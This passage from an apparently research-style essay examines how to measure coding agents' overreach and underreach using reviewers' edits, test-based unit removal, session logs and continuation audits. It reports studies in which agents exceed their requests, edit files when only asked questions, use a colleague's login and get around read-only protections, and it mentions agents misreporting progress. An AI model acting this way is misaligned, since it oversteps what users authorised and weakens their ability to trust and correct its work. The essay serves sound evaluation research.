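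| | Deleted | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| In scope | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| **Total** | **220** | **780** | **1,000** |

With O for overreach and D for deletion, the rule is

P(O | D) = P(D | O) × P(O) ÷ [P(D | O) × P(O) + P(D | not O) × P(not O)]

= (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8)

= 0.10 ÷ 0.22, or about 45%.

A deletion raises the probability of overreach from 20% to 45%, which is informative but not enough to call that particular hunk overreach.

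The result depends heavily on the invented rates. If reviewers deleted only 5% of in-scope hunks, 71% of the deleted hunks would be overreach. With the original deletion rates, if overreach made up 5% of the agent's hunks instead of 20%, only 15% of the deleted hunks would be overreach.

Deletions therefore become weaker evidence of overreach as agents learn to stay within the request, unless the other reasons for deleting code become rarer too. Agents may already be improving in this way, since Tang and colleagues found that misalignment per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, and that overreach made up a shrinking share of it.

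Further evidence can make up for some of this. Suppose a researcher checks whether the purpose of each deleted hunk appears in the request. It is missing for 90% of the overreach hunks and, because requests leave out a lot, for 30% of the in-scope ones. That leaves 90 overreach hunks and 36 in-scope hunks, so 71% of this smaller group is overreach. The check takes some work, but far less than reconstructing the reason for every edit.

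### What an unedited hunk shows

A reviewer who leaves a hunk alone may think it is right, may dislike it but not enough to change it, or may never have read it. In the example, 100 of the 780 hunks that reviewers kept were overreach. Knowing that a reviewer kept a hunk lowers the probability of overreach from 20% to 13%, so it is only mild evidence that the agent stayed within the request.

A kept hunk is even weaker evidence about the agent if reviewers skip some of the code. If they read a random half of the hunks and treat those as before, the deletion rate falls from 22% to 11%. The agent appears to have improved, but 17% of the kept hunks are now overreach. The share of deleted hunks that were overreach stays at 45%. If nobody reads anything, 20% of the kept hunks are overreach, and keeping a hunk is no evidence about the agent.

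Agents' work seems to attract less discussion than people's. In the 2,860 repositories that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* covers, 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones. Among the accepted agent pull requests that Cynthia and colleagues studied, only 1,501 of 6,819 (22%) had review comments. Some reviewers who left no comments probably read the code and had nothing to say, so these figures don't show how much code went unread.

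A more relevant measure is the share of agents' merged pull requests that no human reviewed. In the same repositories, this share fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, while the share for human-written pull requests stayed near 14%. A lack of reviewer response is therefore weaker evidence of approval in data from 2025 than in more recent data.

Review rates also vary by type of change. In projects that merged some work without review, 69% of agents' test changes had no review, compared with 41% of their refactorings and 25% of their bug fixes. An agent that mostly writes tests could receive very few edits because few people review its tests.

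The pull request's author was the only person in the discussion in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, against 21.5% of human ones. For an agent's work, that author is usually the person who ran the agent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* points out that this person's review counts as independent if the agent is the code's author, and as self-review if the agent is a tool. Such a reviewer has an advantage in judging overreach because they know what they asked for, but they have little reason to write down why they changed something.

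Individual reviewers may become less strict over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the share that ended in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval share rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

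Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the study didn't measure code quality directly. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this doesn't settle the question either, because it could simply reflect a longer queue.

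These results don't necessarily conflict with the growth in review coverage, because more pull requests can get a review while each reviewer looks less closely. Agents' code also has a higher survival rate in vibe coding, but Baumann and colleagues warn that this may reflect less scrutiny rather than better code.

### When noisy labels can still rank agents

Someone who only wants to know which of two agents overreaches more doesn't need to classify every deletion correctly. If reviewers delete 50% of overreach hunks and 15% of in-scope hunks for both agents, then

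deletion rate = 15% + 35% × share of hunks that are overreach.

More overreach always means more deletions, so ranking the two agents by deletions also ranks them correctly by overreach, even if most deletions have other causes. This is the best argument for the directional reading. It also applies to additions if both agents are equally likely to face vague requests, requests that grow, and reviewers who want something extra.

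The noise makes differences harder to detect. An agent with 10% overreach would have a deletion rate of 18.5%, and one with 30% would have a rate of 25.5%, so a gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 7. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 550 independent hunks from each agent, compared with about 60 if the labels were perfect.

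More data can't correct a difference in how reviewers treat the agents. In the table, agent A overreaches in 10% of its hunks and agent B in 30%.

| Agent and reviewers | Overreach hunks deleted | In-scope hunks deleted | Overall deletion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, same standards as B | 50% | 15% | 18.5% |
| B, same standards as A | 50% | 15% | 25.5% |
| A, reviewers with stricter views on style | 50% | 25% | 27.5% |
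| B, reviewers who read half the code | 25% | 7.5% | 12.75% |

With stricter reviewers, A looks worse than B. With less careful reviewers, B looks better than A. Neither agent has changed.

Such differences are likely in practice. Core developers modify agents' pull requests somewhat more often than peripheral developers, so an agent that core developers favour may receive more edits. Agents also get different kinds of requests. Tang and colleagues attributed 17.65% of episodes in code editors to underspecified instructions, compared with 11.15% in command-line tools. An agent that people mainly use in an editor could therefore receive more additions for reasons that have little to do with the agent leaving work undone.

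Reviewers' scrutiny may also change at different speeds for different agents. In the study by Yu and colleagues, approval rose between reviewers' earlier and later reviews by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot and 3.8 points for Devin. The estimates for Codex and Cursor were too uncertain to show a change. But among people who had reviewed more than one agent, the average rises for Copilot, Devin and Codex were all between 8.7 and 9.8 points. That comparison covers only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, but it suggests that much of the difference between agents comes from who reviews them.

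It is therefore safer to compare agents on similar tasks with the same reviewers. If that isn't possible, a researcher can judge a sample of each agent's deleted and kept hunks by hand to estimate the two deletion rates, then use them to correct a larger set of data from the same reviewers:

overreach share = (overall deletion rate − in-scope deletion rate) ÷ (overreach deletion rate − in-scope deletion rate).

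For agent A, with the stricter reviewers, this gives (27.5 − 25) ÷ (50 − 25), or 10%. For agent B, with the less careful reviewers, it gives (12.75 − 7.5) ÷ (25 − 7.5), or 30%. The correction becomes unreliable when the two deletion rates are close together, and impossible when they are equal, because reviewers' deletions then provide no information about overreach.

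## Checking the reading against independent evidence

To estimate how often reviewers delete overreach, a researcher first has to know which hunks were overreach. The deletions can't show this, because it is unclear whether they signal overreach. Independent evidence can come from running the code without a given hunk, from what people wrote before and after the agent worked, or from raters who judge each hunk without knowing what the reviewer did with it.

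### Removing code and rerunning the tests

In November 2026, Goel and colleagues introduced a method called Delta Residue Attribution. It finds needed code, meaning code whose removal makes the tests for the task fail, in five steps:

1. Replay the agent's file edits on the base version, recording which step wrote or deleted each line. Drop the run if the result doesn't match the patch that the agent submitted.
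2. Split the patch into units. A unit is a block of changed lines in one file, and two blocks with only one unchanged line between them count as one unit. So does a whole new or deleted file.
3. Sort the units into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and changes to comments or formatting.
4. Return one unit to its base version, keep the rest of the patch, and rerun the task's tests. The unit is needed if a test fails and unneeded if they all pass.
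5. Put the unit back and repeat the test for each of the others. Then trace the unneeded units to the steps that wrote them.

The result for a patch with k units is

needed share = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ) ÷ k,

where nᵢ is 1 if the tests fail without unit i, and 0 if they pass. The paper calls this share necessity precision.

In the paper's example, `parse_date("")` raises an error, and the issue asks for it to return `None`. The agent's patch has four units.

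| Unit | Why the agent wrote it | Tests without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check of the input's type | To try out an idea | Pass | Unneeded |
| A line that writes to a debug log | To see what was happening | Pass | Unneeded |
| The code that returns `None` | To fix the bug | Fail | Needed |
| A new name for a local variable | To tidy up the fix | Pass | Unneeded |

The needed share is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4, or 25%. Real patches rarely contain leftovers like the debug log. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code units in the study's main dataset came from debugging steps, while 83% came from steps when the agent was writing its fix.

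### How much of the agents' code was needed

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 runs in which GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, using one of 18 models, had solved its task. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 Python tasks, and the rest from DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five languages. They graded developers' patches for the same tasks the same way.

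| | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Agent patches | 6,728 | 932 |
| Needed share of agents' code | 88.7% | 79.7% |
| Needed share of developers' code | 86.4% | 78.5% |
| Tests, as a share of extra edits | 61% | 26% |
| Code, as a share of extra edits | 21% | 58% |

Extra edits are the unneeded units plus all the agent's changes to tests. The method can't grade the test changes because the benchmark resets the test files before running its own tests.

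On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. This ratio is inflated because it counts the models' tests but not the developers'. Without test files, the ratio is 1.09, and for code alone it is 0.86.

Judged by the tests alone, 33% of the developers' code units were unneeded when every unit counts equally. The developers' needed share is higher than this implies, at 86.4%, because it is an average over patches, and half of their patches have only one unit, which the method always counts as needed. About 26% of the agents' code was unneeded when every unit counts equally.

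A third of the developers' code is unlikely to have been pointless, so the tests probably miss some of what it does. The researchers therefore added a stronger check. For each unit classified as unneeded, a language model wrote short scripts that call the changed code. The researchers ran these scripts on the full patch, the patch without that unit, and the developer's patch. They reclassified the unit as needed if removing it changed the results and the developer's patch gave the same results as the full patch.

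With this check, the paper reports that only 3% of developers' code units are unneeded. That figure matches the average over patches, while counting every unit equally gives about 5%. Counting units equally also reverses the comparison with agents, whose share of needed units goes from 2.3 percentage points above the developers' to 4.5 points below.

The design of the check explains at least part of this reversal. When the patch under test is the developer's own, any unit that affects the results automatically matches the developer's patch. The check reclassified 84% of the developers' unneeded units but only 35% of the agents', even though removing a unit changed the results about equally often (84% and 89%). If a unit counts as needed whenever removing it changes the results, agents are 0.8 points ahead. The study therefore doesn't settle whether agents or developers write more excess code,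 but it shows that patch size is a poor measure of excess code.

The best candidates for overreach are the 1,586 agent units (45% of those checked) that changed the program's behaviour in a way the developer's patch did not. Another 408 had no effect that the scripts could detect.

Removing one unit at a time can also mislead. Suppose `fetch` and the function that calls it both reject empty addresses. The tests still pass when either check is removed alone, so both count as unneeded, although one has to stay. The study also leaves out overreach that breaks the tests, because it covers only patches that pass. In the astropy case from *Adversarial Review*, the 32-line patch with the unrequested changes failed the benchmark's tests, while a 24-line patch without them passed.

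Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would delete the units that the method flags. Goel and colleagues instead checked whether the flagged units were in functions that the developer had left alone, and 43% were. The flag predicted this better than the size of the unit, which did no better than chance.

### Three standards for the same code

Whether the tests need a piece of code, whether the user asked for it, and whether the reviewer wants it are separate questions.

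| Code | Needed by the tests | Asked for in the request | Wanted by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The timeout in `fetch`, if the tests use a fake `get` that always answers at once | No | Yes | Yes |
| A cache in `fetch` that the user requested, although `get` already has one | No | Yes | No |
| Fixes for two extra issues in SymPy, a Python mathematics library | Yes | No | Yes |
| The line `log(url)` | No | No | No |

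The timeout is an example of requested code that the tests don't need. The fake `get` never delays, so removing the timeout doesn't make any test fail. Such gaps are common in some benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark. The most common problem was overly lenient tests, many of which barely checked the required behaviour.

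The SymPy task shows the opposite. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the task description covers only one issue, a missing answer from the function `nthroot_mod`. The original pull request fixed that issue and two others, and its tests cover all three. To pass, an agent must also fix the two problems that the description doesn't mention. Delta Residue Attribution would count the code for those two fixes as needed, even though it goes beyond the request.

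OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its older models had not solved consistently. In 18.8% of them, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention, and in 35.5% they required a particular implementation. These tasks were unusually difficult, so the shares are probably lower across the whole benchmark.

A model can pass such tests by remembering the original fix from its training data. One task in Django, a web framework, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. The needed share may therefore be too favourable to agents on well-known tasks.

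Reviewers apply a third standard, but not always consistently. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. They would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. The adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that their projects had already merged.

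The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't work, broke other code or was of poor quality, which included being too long. A rejection for any of these reasons doesn't show whether the agent added unrequested code or wrote requested code badly. If maintainers would reject a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted, one reviewer's deletion is weak evidence of what the project wants, and even weaker evidence of what the user asked for.

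### Why removing code can't reveal omissions

Delta Residue Attribution works by removing code, so it can't detect code that the agent failed to write. Suppose the agent adds the timeout to `fetch` but forgets the check for empty addresses, and the tests cover only the timeout. The needed share is 100%, although the agent did only half of the work. If the tests did cover empty addresses, the patch would fail and the study would exclude it. A high needed share is therefore evidence against excess code, but not evidence that the work is complete.

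A researcher could test the reviewer's additions the same way, by removing them one at a time from the merged version and running tests based on the request. If a test fails without the check for empty addresses, the agent left out something necessary. If the reviewer deleted old code, the researcher would put it back and run a test that checks for its removal.

These tests have to be based on the request. Reviewers often write code and its test together, and that test will fail without the code whether or not anyone asked for the code.

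### Requests and review comments

Overreach and underreach are relative to the request, so the request is the most direct evidence. The researcher needs the request as it was worded when the agent started, along with any later instructions and the project's standing rules.

A validation study that used only precise requests would probably underestimate how often agents overreach. Such requests are the easiest to judge, but they aren't typical, and agents behave differently when they receive them. *Overeager Coding Agents* compares pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the prompt states what the agent may do. Claude Code overreached in none of the tasks with this statement and in 17.1% of those without it.

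A language model can compare a patch with the request with little effort, but it may miss much of the unneeded code. Goel and colleagues showed models their own finished patches and the issue, and asked them to justify each hunk and drop any they couldn't. By the stronger check, 65.7% of the code units the models dropped were unneeded, but the models found only 35.5% of all unneeded units.

Review comments can show why a reviewer objected to a line. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that a study by Haider and Zimmermann found 12 recurring themes in 19,450 comments on specific lines of 3,177 agent pull requests. A language model assigned the themes, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* notes that the researchers checked its labels against only one person's.

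Comments won't explain most silent edits, though. In another study summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, the median pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether an agent or a human wrote it. A sample of edits with comments would also over-represent changes that reviewers thought worth arguing about.

### Objections in session logs

Session logs often contain both the request and the developer's reaction. In their study of 20,574 sessions, Tang and colleagues count an action as overreach if it went beyond the request and the developer objected.

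In one session, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the slides to 4:3. The developer replied that the whole presentation should be 16:9 landscape, so somebody had to undo the edit. A diff would show only that a setting had changed and then changed back, but the log shows that the developer had asked for an explanation rather than an edit.

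A language model extracted 29,896 possible episodes of misalignment from the logs. A second pass removed those that the quoted messages didn't support, which left 16,118. Of these, 10.20% involved overreach, or about 1,640 episodes, roughly 8 for every 100 sessions. The overreach share was 11.50% in code editors and 7.80% in command-line tools.

Requiring an objection excludes many possible cases. In 14.97% of the records that the second pass removed, the agent was faulted for doing something unrequested, but the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. There are about 2,060 such records, more than the number of overreach episodes that remained. Some of these developers may have liked the extra work, while others may have deleted it without comment.

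Two people checked 200 of the final episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. Two researchers also labeled the type of misalignment in a sample of 100 episodes and gave identical labels to 79%. The language model matched their agreed labels in 84%. A sample of that size would contain only about ten cases of overreach, so the accuracy of the overreach label is uncertain.

The study has no matching category for underreach. Its seven main types include breaking an explicit instruction, misunderstanding the developer and misreporting progress. An omission could fall under any of these. For example, if an agent says it has finished but has left out the check for empty addresses, this might count as misreporting.

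### Continuing real sessions to look for overreach

Logs cover only the situations that happened to arise. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) created situations in which an agent might go too far. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through. A language model then played the user and the environment for up to three more exchanges, while the model under test played the agent. Testing three models in three situations for each session produced 900 audits.

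The audits compare an agent's actions with its "effective mandate", which is what a reasonable user would think they had authorised. This depends on the request, any explicit limits, any permission to do more, and approvals from earlier in the session. For each action outside the core request, a language model assesses whether the task required it, whether it would surprise the user, and whether it broke a stated limit. The audits don't cover agents that do too little.

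The model gave each audit a score from 1 to 10, where 1 means the agent stayed within its mandate. About seven in ten audits scored 1, and the averages for the three tested models ranged from 1.38 to 1.53. Separate checks tested for one specific action in each situation.

| Situation | What counted as going too far | Share of audits, by model |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | Editing, creating or deleting files | 6% to 31% |
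| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's is nearby | Using the colleague's login | 1% to 6% |
| The file that needs editing is read-only | Getting around the protection | 87% to 94% |

The results for read-only files depended heavily on what the user had said. A read-only file might be protected on purpose or just have the wrong settings. When the researchers added a project rule against editing such files, two of the models stopped getting around the protection, and the third, Kimi K3, got around it in 13% of audits.

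To validate the three specific checks, a person judged 30 audits without seeing the language model's answers. The person's judgments matched the model's in every case the person could decide in the situations with the login and the read-only file, and in 7 of 10 cases for the questions. When the question cases are weighted to represent all audits of this kind, the person judged only about 55% of those the model had flagged to be overreach. In all three disagreements, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the person didn't think mattered. Lim and Neo kept the stricter rule, which counts these edits as overreach. Anyone who asks people to judge reviewers' edits will have to decide in advance how to treat such changes.

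### A blind test of the directional labels

The evidence so far concerns agents' work in general. To test whether deletions are signs of overreach and additions are signs of underreach, raters would have to compare a sample of reviewers' edits with the original requests. They shouldn't know whether the reviewer added or deleted the code, because that could suggest the expected answer.

This is possible because every edit in the four categories can be shown as a change to the base version. Either the agent made the change and a human reversed it, or the agent didn't make it and a human did. The raters see the base version and the change, and judge only whether the request calls for the change.

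| Reviewer's edit | Change the raters see | Directional label | Answer that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes code the agent added | New code appears | Overreach | No |
| Restores code the agent removed | Old code disappears | Overreach | No |
| Adds new code | New code appears | Underreach | Yes |
| Deletes old code the agent left in place | Old code disappears | Underreach | Yes |

For `fetch`, the raters would see the logging line and the check for empty addresses in the same form, as proposed new code. They wouldn't know that the agent had written one and the reviewer the other.

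The study could work as follows:

1. Collect merged pull requests for which the original request and the agent version are available. Remove moved code and set rewrites aside.
2. Draw 100 hunks for each of the four kinds of edit, and another 100 agent hunks that reviewers kept. Take at most one hunk from each pull request, and limit the number from any one project.
3. Show two raters each change, the request, the project's rules and any surrounding code they need to understand it. Hide who made the change, the review comments and the final result.
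4. Have the raters answer yes, no or unclear without consulting each other.
5. Compare their answers with the directional labels.

The raters need a rule for details the request doesn't state. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), which examines whether benchmark tests go beyond the task description, has a good one to start from. The auditor imagines competent developers who know the project but haven't seen the original fix. A detail is settled if the description states it or leaves those developers only one reasonable choice. For reviewers' edits, the rule should also count a change as settled if the requested work can't function without it.

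Suppose the raters judge 100 deleted agent hunks and never answer "unclear". Both say "no" to 45, both say "yes" to 35, and they disagree on 20, with each saying "no" to half of those. They agree on 80% of the hunks, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Each rater says "no" to 55 hunks and "yes" to 45, so they would agree by chance on 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, of hunks. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505), or about 0.60, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

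The precision of the overreach label is the share of these deletions that really were overreach. It is between 45% and 65%, depending on how a third rater settles the 20 disagreements. With only 100 hunks, sampling error adds about 10 percentage points in either direction.

Interpreting this result requires the raters' answers on the hunks that reviewers kept. If the raters say "no" to 15% of those hunks, a deletion is a useful sign of overreach, much as in the earlier Bayes' rule example. If they say "no" to half of them, deleted hunks are hardly more likely to be overreach than kept ones.

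Additions have no such comparison group, because work that both the agent and the reviewer left out doesn't appear in any hunk. To find it, raters would have to list what each request called for and check the agent version against the list. That would also show what share of the agent's omissions reviewers had corrected.

Similar studies suggest that agreement between raters could be low. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 review comments into bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and pairs of experts agreed on 48% to 75% of them. *VeeReview* (2026) had people label pull requests by agents and humans, and required a kappa of at least 0.61 but got 0.154. For one set of labels, a rater's answers also tracked whether the project had merged the pull request, despite instructions to ignore this. Hiding the outcome is therefore safer than telling raters to ignore it.

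Clear cases may be easier to judge. For *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), two of the researchers separately judged whether a task's description or its repository determined what a test checked, without seeing the automatic labels. One researcher thought neither determined this for 3 of the 30 control items, and the other thought so for 1.

No published study appears to have run this kind of test on reviewers' edits. Goel and colleagues have prepared 80 units for people to label as required or over-editing. Two language models have labelled them and agree on 72, but there are no human labels yet. Goel and colleagues also plan to show people the models' suggested labels, which could influence their answers. Even when complete, the labelling wouldn't measure the precision of reviewers' deletions, because the units come from benchmark patches that no reviewer edited.
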